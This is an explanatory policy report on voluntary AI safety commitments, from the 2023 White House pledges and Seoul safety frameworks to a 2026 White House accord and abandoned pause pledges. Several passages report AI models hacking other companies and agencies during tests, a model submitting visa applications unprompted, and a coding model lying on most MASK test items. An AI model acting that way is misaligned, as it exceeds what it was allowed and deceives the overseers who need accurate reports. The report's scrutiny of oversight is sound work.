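The seven companies that signed in July 2023 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

1. red-team their models, meaning that staff and outsiders would try to make the models do harm
2. share information about risks with governments and with one another
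3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
4. reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities
5. develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made a picture or recording
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer.

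The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect. The Biden administration also presented them as an interim measure. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the government as moving "urgently on regulatory action". Biden issued an executive order on AI that October, but Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and Congress has not passed a law on the same issues. The voluntary commitments have therefore outlasted the binding order, perhaps because nobody had to enforce them.

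The July text also left a gap in coverage because it applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier, then set by models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. If the frontier moves as better models come out, a company that stays slightly behind the leader never has to apply the commitments. The September text instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

### Sixteen companies and 480 scores

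In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They accepted only material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, policies and technical reports. A company got a 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 if they didn't or if the search found no documents.

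In the seventh commitment, for example, the companies promise to empower their trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy and protect children. Each of these became one indicator. A company with good evidence for the first three and none for protecting children would score 75 percent. The indicators are much easier to score than the original commitment, but they aren't demanding. A company with one solid safety paper could get the same 1 for advancing safety research as a company with a hundred safety researchers.

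OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, equivalent to four. The average was 54 percent in the published version and 53 percent in a preprint by Wang and colleagues. At least one company got full marks on six of the eight commitments, so other companies' lack of evidence on those six was not because the promises were impossible to document.

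The companies did worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17 percent, and eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over 50 percent. Some of the zeros matter less because several signatories largely do not develop models and have few weights to steal. But a thief with a frontier model's weights could run it without its developer's safeguards, so this is one of the commitments where failure could do the most harm to outsiders.

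### What the scores leave open

A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Only the sixth commitment required the companies to publish anything, and a company might guard its weights well but refuse to describe how. Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that most companies could reveal more without hurting themselves. For instance, a company could confirm that it has a program to detect insider threats without explaining how the program works.

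High scores may be too generous, since they rest on the companies' own accounts. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, looked at what companies did to carry out some of the promises. OpenAI paid people to report bugs, but not problems with its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, from their programs. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies' safety work, said that such programs arguably still complied because the promises were worded so vaguely.

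Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments mention explicitly. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, a possible precursor. According to the Washington Post, OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A yes-or-no indicator for internal red-teaming does not distinguish rushed testing from careful testing.

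The scores are even weaker evidence about whether the commitments changed anything. When the first companies signed, *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* said that they might already be following most of the commitments. Wang and colleagues had no baseline scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of similar companies that never signed. Their automated search also covered each company's actions since the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn a point for something it did before it signed. For Apple, that period included about 18 months before signing and only five after.

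The six highest scorers all signed in the first round and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Inflection, the seventh company in that round, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. The early signers may have taken their promises more seriously, but they are also large companies that publish a lot about their models. Forum membership probably also raised their scores directly, because two of the indicators concern having a forum for sharing information.

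### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

To find out whether signing changes behavior, researchers need companies that didn't sign and a measure that the signers don't control. The American chemical industry has both. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a program called Responsible Care. Members had to endorse principles and codes on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely, but in the early years the association had no explicit penalties for ignoring them. Federal law required plants to report their toxic releases every year, whether or not their owners belonged to the program.

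Andrew King and Michael Lenox used those reports in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed several thousand plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted the releases by each chemical's toxicity, and adjusted for differences in size and line of business. The program had attracted a disproportionate number of heavy polluters, and its members improved no faster than other firms, and in some tests more slowly.

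Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reported an even worse result in 2013, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. After correcting for which firms chose to join, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the program. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of reductions. The program's good reputation may have contributed to the increase by reducing the pressure on its members.

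The same two researchers got the opposite result for accidents. Using data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2010, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. An effect that large deserves some suspicion, since corrections for self-selection depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test. Outside certification, which the association began to require in the mid-2000s, may also account for part of the improvement.

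If both findings are right, the likely reason is that chemical companies had more to lose from accidents than from routine pollution. An explosion can kill a company's own workers, wreck its plant and make the news. A steady release of a toxic but legal chemical mostly harms the neighbors, who may never trace their illness to the plant.

Pledges do not always attract careful firms. In the chemical industry, dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, perhaps because they had more to gain from a better reputation.

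### The accord of September 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all admitted that their models had hacked other companies and government agencies during supposedly controlled tests, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded by drafting a set of principles and circulating it among other chief executives. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before.

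On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All of these companies except xAI had made the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which had also made them, had representatives at the White House lunch but did not sign.

The accord is under 400 words long. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe its main promises:

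- "Robust internal controls" to monitor what models can do and keep them from hacking other systems in ways the company did not intend.
- Internal staff with enough authority to oversee those controls.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of each company's board to review the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked AFP who would punish a company that broke it, which the text does not specify. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology's growth, so the companies had little reason to fear that a bad record would lead to regulation. His administration had already shown that it would punish an AI company severely when it blacklisted Anthropic, but it did so because Anthropic refused to drop a safeguard.

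The accord also contained little that was new. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were taking some of the steps or had already promised them, and the 2023 commitments already included outside testing. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, so that decision can't be credited to the accord either.

### What has happened since

Trump soon created a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who had handled the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that in October the task force told AI companies to report any rogue behavior by their products and fix it immediately. A State Department spokesman had said that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during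 testing. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies agreed to a timetable with the task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines, which are also voluntary.

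| Deadline | Promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company names a team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names an auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
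| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | Whether the company reports a meeting |

None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so it is too soon to judge whether the companies will meet them. Their promise to hire auditors by the end of the year suggests that at least some companies had not hired any in the two months after signing.

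### Judging the accord by the lessons of 2023

Wang and colleagues ended their study with three recommendations. A commitment should be precise about its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. It should target particular companies or one layer of the AI supply chain. And it should let the public verify compliance, for example through a report from each company six months after signing.

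The accord is not very precise. Nobody can test whether controls are "robust", and each company will decide for itself what counts as a "minimum" standard. A company that promises only to aim to hold a board meeting can fail to hold one without breaking its promise. The passage on hacking is easier to check, because an outsider who learns that a company's model has broken into a hospital's network can see that the controls failed. Like the chemical industry's accidents, break-ins also embarrass the company and give identifiable victims reason to complain. If the accord changes what companies do, it will probably be in how they prevent their models from being used for hacking.

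The accord is better targeted than the 2023 commitments, which applied the same eight promises to model developers and to companies that mostly used other companies' models. All six signatories build AI models, though Nvidia earns most of its money from chips. But the narrower list leaves out Microsoft, which is developing its own models and holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The external auditor is an advance over 2023, when nobody was responsible for verification. How much it helps depends on who sees the results, and the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. The companies have not promised to publish the findings. Stan notes that the audits have no deadline. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

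A board committee could act on a bad audit without telling the public, but the committee's independence varies by company. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so the directors who review compliance keep their seats only as long as he wants them there. A private audit makes it more likely that somebody inside the company knows about a breach. It does much less to inform the customers, legislators and press who could impose a penalty.

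No company has signed a promise at the White House like this example, which follows all three recommendations: "By 30 June 2027, an evaluator that we do not control will publish its findings on whether our models can reach the open internet from our test environment."

### The case for voluntary pledges

Supporters mostly defend these pledges as a way to act while legislators argue. The accord went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week, whereas Congress has failed for years to agree on a federal AI law. Several people told Transformer that the 2023 commitments were a good first step because they were quick and flexible and gave policymakers prototypes of possible rules. An Amazon executive called them "a foundation" for the company's work with governments around the world. Companies later made more detailed safety promises at the Seoul summit in 2024.

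The accord's last paragraph similarly suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but lists questions that it leaves open. Even Barbry, who doubts that self-regulation will work, told AFP that companies can't simply ignore such codes when calls for regulation are growing.

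The Pentagon's case gives this argument some support, since senators borrowed the wording of an existing directive for their bill. A written promise gives legislators a text that companies have already accepted, and the companies will find it awkward to call the same duties unworkable later. But the argument holds only if legislators want to act. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. The 2023 commitments were also a stopgap, and after three years no federal law has replaced them.

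A pledge can also make a law less likely, because politicians can cite the pledge instead of legislating. On 21 September, according to AFP, more than 20 governments, including Germany's and Canada's, said that the most advanced models should face compulsory tests and independent review. The United States did not join them, and eight days later it had a voluntary promise of independent reviews from the companies. Nobody has shown that the companies offered the accord to prevent regulation, but they were facing demands for regulation, and their draft contained no penalties.

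In 2024 Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that the world would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". The accord promises external assessments. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the task force has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027, when an auditor hired on December 31, 2026 would have had about six weeks to examine highly complex AI systems.

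## The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks they produced

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would say in advance when a model would be too dangerous to build or release. The 2023 White House commitments had not required this. Each company agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how it tests for and handles severe risks from its most capable models. The deadline was the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

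AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The companies undertook to:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and explain how they chose them
- describe how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and what they would do if a model reached one (in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy it at all)
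- report publicly on how they were carrying this out, except where the harm from disclosure would clearly outweigh the benefit
- explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

A note to the Seoul commitments says that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Companies could change their approach later but had to publish their reasons. They also repeated most of the White House commitments, including the promise to report on what their models can do and where they fail.

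Most of these duties leave a lot to the company's judgment, but anyone can check whether it met the duty to publish a framework by a given date.

### Who published a framework

Four more companies signed later: 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia. An update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additional signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

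| What the company had published | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| A framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | None |
| A first framework after the summit, by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | Magic, Nvidia |
| A draft in February 2025 and a final version that August | xAI | None |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung | None |
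| No framework by March 2026 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

Companies that published after the deadline were at most a few weeks late, since METR (2025) had already counted twelve frameworks in March, including xAI's draft. In the two partial cases, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarized its existing rules on AI and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

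The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test, under which a company could publish on time and still fail by leaving out something it had promised to include. In February 2025 it concluded that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet at least one part of the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found thresholds based on dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve frameworks, but not in those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. The Seoul text allowed other kinds of threshold, so this does not by itself prove a breach. But Cohere's framework concentrates on matters such as malware and discriminatory outputs rather than the severe risks that governments had in mind.

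Several of the documents have since changed a lot. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had also published or updated fuller frameworks by July 2026, as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union.

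### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) scored all twelve documents. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. They based 65 weighted criteria on standard practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a company could score from 0 to 100 percent, with 0 meaning that its framework did not mention the practice. Firm wording such as "we will" earned a higher score than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

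One criterion is whether a company has described the most harm it is willing to risk. Meta scored 75 percent because it lists specific outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Google scored 10 percent for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining that phrase.

Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI scored 33 percent. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. The last column below shows what a company would score if it copied the best practice found in any framework for each criterion.

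| Dimension | What it covers | Median (%) | Best company (%) | Best practices combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers | 16 | OpenAI, 32 | 47 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is tolerable and setting thresholds | 17 | OpenAI, 28 | 39 |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and monitoring | 21 | Anthropic, 41 | 54 |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks them and what they disclose | 20 | Anthropic, 49 | 75 |

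Across all four dimensions, the combined best practices would score 54 percent, three times the median. (The study's summary gives 51 percent, because it uses a lower figure for risk analysis than the detailed results do.)

The gap is largest in governance, which companies could improve without a scientific breakthrough. Banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, yet only Anthropic's framework sets up a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve do not mention internal audit. Risk analysis is harder to improve by copying other industries. No company states what probability of severe harm it would accept, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for doing this well may not exist yet.

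The 54 percent figure probably overstates what a leading developer could easily promise. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five companies with the most advanced models. G42, an Emirati company, did better than all five on outside audits by promising one every year. A company that does not expect to build a dangerous model soon can promise strict safeguards without expecting to apply them soon. G42's framework came third overall, but SaferAI helped write it, which is a reason for some extra caution about that score.

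Like the scores for the White House commitments, these scores measure documents rather than conduct, and they cover only the frameworks. Meta scored 21 percent and Google 20, but on a separate scorecard that also counted research and model reports, Google scored 20 percent and Meta 5. xAI earned credit for promising in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report.

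### How wording decides whether anyone could catch a breach

Google and xAI revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and two of the changes show that a few words can matter a great deal.

Google sets a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Version 2.0 of its framework described this as "substantially accelerating" progress, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0, from September 2025, kept "substantially accelerating" but replaced the figure and the dates with "historical rates". If Google's own measurements showed research going 2.2 times as fast as in 2020–2024, an employee or auditor could have pointed to the old figure and said that the model had crossed the threshold. A manager could now answer that 2.2 times isn't substantial, or pick a different period for comparison.

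xAI's change concerned emergencies. In its February 2025 draft it undertook to notify law enforcement "immediately", but in the August version it wrote "we may notify". If xAI learned of such an emergency and told nobody, it would be breaking the first promise and keeping the second.

Neither company clearly justified weakening these passages, although signatories to the Seoul text were meant to publish their reasons for changing their approach. Google announced its revision under the title "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". The title was partly fair, since the revision added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. But readers of the announcement could discover that Google had removed the figure only by comparing the two versions line by line.

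### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Companies usually publish a model card, which describes a model's abilities and limits and how they tested it. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, while advertising it as ahead of its rivals "by meaningful margins". Within days Google made the model available to all its free users.

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the release with what Google had promised at Seoul, at the White House and under a voluntary G7 code. Google told them that it had tested the model beforehand and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer when they asked whether British or American government evaluators had tested the model. According to TIME's later account, a Google product head said in early April that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would come with the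 production launch. Google published a short card 22 days after the release, and on 28 April added 17 pages on specific tests, in which it concluded that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. Google mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

The activist group PauseAI built a campaign on the Seoul text. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes a demonstration at Google DeepMind's London office as the group's biggest yet. On 29 August, PauseAI UK (2025) published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, signed by 60 British parliamentarians, about Google's "failure to honour" the commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name its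 outside testers and the dates of their tests.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and others. It named three other testers to TIME, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said it had given the institute access only after the model's release.

Google could defend its timing. The Seoul signatories promised to report publicly but did not say when, and the commitments do not define deployment. The signatories also promised to consider the results of outside tests only "as appropriate", so Google did not clearly breach the commitments by leaving the British institute out of testing before release. Google's silence about its testers is harder to defend. It had promised to explain how outsiders helped assess its models, but for five months it did not say whether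 a government institute had been involved. Calling the model "experimental" was also a weak excuse once Google had offered it to hundreds of millions of people.

The campaign got some facts out of Google, including an awkward one about the British institute. Whether it changed anything else is less clear. Google had published its test results four months before the letter, and in June it had published the longer report it announced in May. In its reply, Google accepted none of the letter's three requests. Nearly all the pressure on Google to keep its promise came from journalists and activists. The press accounts include no complaint from the British government, which had received the promise and was delaying its own plans to regulate AI.

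Other signatories found similar gaps. OpenAI published the safety report on its Deep Research tool 22 days after releasing the tool. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". That argument has some support in the Seoul text, which covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But it lets a company skip the report on a widely used model because the company has a stronger one.

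### Did the summit cause the frameworks?

Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google on 17 May 2024. When Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments, they promised to do what they had already done. Google also published before signing, but only four days before, and it may have timed its publication for the summit.

The other thirteen original signatories are therefore the fairest test. By March 2025, seven of them had published a framework or a draft. Meta published its framework on 3 February, a week before the deadline, and xAI published a draft the same month. The summit date probably explains much of the timing, because companies that had gone without such a policy for years would be unlikely to finish one in the same few weeks by coincidence.

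The Seoul commitments explain less about why the seven companies wrote frameworks at all. METR had proposed the idea in 2023, and the British government had published guidance on such policies that October. Three leading developers had already provided examples. The European Union was also preparing rules for the most powerful models, which gave companies with European customers a reason to write one. Some of the seven might have published frameworks in 2025 or 2026 without the summit.

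Comparing signatories with other companies gives only weak evidence about whether signing led companies to publish frameworks. All twelve companies with frameworks in METR's count had signed, while the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published one. But screening could produce the same pattern if companies signed because they already had a framework or meant to write one, as Magic and Nvidia perhaps did when they joined later.

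Six of the thirteen did not deliver what they had promised, which is strong evidence that a signature alone is not enough. The four that published nothing are a French company, a Chinese company, an Emirati research institute, and the much-reduced Inflection. No government is known to have penalized any of them. Fear of embarrassment may have worked better on American companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which sell to cautious corporate customers and appear in every comparison of AI safety policies.

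The Seoul pledge probably caused several companies to publish safety frameworks sooner than they would have, and perhaps led a few to write one they would otherwise have skipped. This effect is better documented than that of most AI pledges. But writing a framework takes little more than staff time, and each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can keep the promise to publish without giving up any model it wants to release.

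xAI's case suggests how little a published threshold may weigh once a product is ready. Its February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them, as Stelling and colleagues note. In August it published the final framework, without those thresholds. xAI could fairly say that a draft had never bound it, and nobody outside the company knows why it took the thresholds out. But the draft did not stop the release, and once the final version appeared, Grok 4 was no longer over any line that xAI had drawn in it for cybersecurity.

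## Laboratories' promises to stop when models become too dangerous

At Seoul, the companies promised not to build or release a model whose risks they could not reduce. Anthropic had already made a more detailed version of this promise, called a pause pledge, in 2023. A pause pledge commits a company to stop training or releasing a model if it crosses a stated danger threshold without adequate safeguards. To keep the pledge, the company might have to withhold its best product while rivals go on selling theirs.

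### How the pledge works

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models for capabilities that would make them much more dangerous, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. A model that reached one of these capability thresholds would need certain safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop criminals from stealing its weights. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training the model or hold back its release until they were.

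If tests in March showed a half-trained model guiding a chemistry student through most of the steps to make a nerve agent, and the filters to block such requests would take until June, Anthropic would have to wait three months. It could shorten the wait by finishing the filters sooner, so the pledge gave it a reason to start safety work early, which a flat ban on dangerous models would not have done.

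Anthropic gave up very little by making the pledge in 2023, because no model was near the thresholds. The pledge also depended on Anthropic's own tests. A company that relies on its own tests can avoid stopping by deciding that its model is just below a threshold, and outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise. The simple rule for keeping or breaking a pledge leaves out this possibility.

### When models reached the thresholds

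Anthropic first applied its stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They included filters against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring these safeguards. It said that testing was "inherently challenging" and that determining a model's status took longer as the model approached the threshold, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a Centre for the Governance of AI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025).

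This is some of the best evidence that a pause pledge influenced a company. Anthropic was unsure, and it chose the more demanding option. But the safeguards were ready, so it did not have to delay anything. It is not known to have ever stopped a model under the 2023 policy. About a week before the release, it also narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Theft by employees with access to the weights is among the hardest to prevent, so Anthropic may have dropped the requirement because it could not meet it in time.

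Other companies have had disputes over their requirements close to a release. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several that the Midas Project has tracked:

- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. Critics said that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI answered that its wording was ambiguous and that the rule applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.
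- The same month Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google had promised new evaluations after any "material increase in performance", but at first it pointed to those for the older model. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report.
- In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

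The xAI case is close to an open breach. The OpenAI dispute is less clear-cut, and the disputed text is public. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards at the High level for cybersecurity that include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". This requirement does not mention autonomy, but the neighboring description of the risk does. The text therefore gives OpenAI's reading some support, but the critics' reading is more natural.

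### Clauses about competitors

As models approached the thresholds, companies were also changing what they had promised to do when models reached them. Many of the changes involved a competitor clause, which loosens a company's safety promise if rivals do not make or keep a similar one. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published frameworks referred to competitors' models in this way, explicitly or implicitly.

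Anthropic's original exception was very narrow, saying that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it replaced this with a much broader exception, under which it might lower its safeguards if any other developer, including an ordinary competitor, passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then argue for US regulation to reduce the overall risk.

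OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had no such term. In April 2025 OpenAI added one that lets it adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released or built a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and stay more protective than the other developer.

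The same document contains OpenAI's pause pledge. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI writes itself. After the halt, the safeguards must keep the risk low enough during development, as judged by an internal advisory group whose recommendations OpenAI's leaders can reject.

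Google DeepMind added a clause in February 2025 under which its adoption of the safety protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that clause in September 2025 but kept a narrower one that allows it to relax security for a model no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, tied its threshold to what other models could do. A model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that could not happen without "this particular model". Suppose Meta trains a model that can plan a devastating cyberattack, and a rival has already released a model that can do the same. Under a literal reading of the definition, Meta's model is not critical because attackers could use the rival's, so Meta would not have to invoke an exception or tell anyone about it.

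### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the same month it refused to give up its last two limits on military use. The new version dropped the commitment to pause if Anthropic could not meet its own safety requirements. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described what remained as a "consideration" of pausing that depends on competitors.

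Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". If Anthropic stopped alone, users would get their models from developers who might be less careful, and Anthropic would have less influence on how the industry handled the danger.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. In remarks that Gallagher quotes, he described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If admitting a capability meant a ruinous delay, everyone involved would want the tests to show that the model lacked it. Karnofsky did not think that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

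Kaplan's reason is plausible, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and the pledge was worth making only if it could hold when stopping hurt the company. Karnofsky's point that a company may report danger more honestly when the report will not shut down its main project is harder to answer. But the pressure to understate danger comes from letting the company judge itself, and Anthropic could have reduced it by giving outside evaluators the power to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. The new policy partly addresses this by providing for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and of whether the company has followed its own procedures. These reviews improve the chance that someone notices a problem, but the policy also requires Anthropic to do less about one.

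Gallagher notes that two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted this outcome in July 2024. They argued that companies would "easily" discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate lost returns. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

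Customers do not seem to have minded much that Anthropic did not keep its pledge. Gallagher put the company's annual revenue rate at nearly $20 billion in the spring. By the end of July it had passed $65 billion, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. Anthropic might have grown faster if it had kept the pledge, but any lost revenue was too small to see from outside.

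Some restraint continued after the pledge was abandoned. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws, and in June it released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended on national security grounds. Even without a pledge, a company may decide to wait when it sees a danger, and a government can make it stop.

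### Grading the retreat

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. Some of the evidence came from a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts gave letter grades for the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. The indicators had no fixed weights.

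Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where 4.0 is an A, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32 and the rest less than 1. Anthropic also got the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B-minus. Reviewers criticized it for giving up the strictest promise in the industry, but its policy was still the most detailed.

These grades depend heavily on who gives them. Individual grades are confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed. Several reviewers, and the institute itself, campaign for stronger limits on AI. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, against building superintelligence, so a company could lose marks just for disagreeing with the institute's politics. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, cannot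 verify what companies tell it, and may miss things like a good safety culture.

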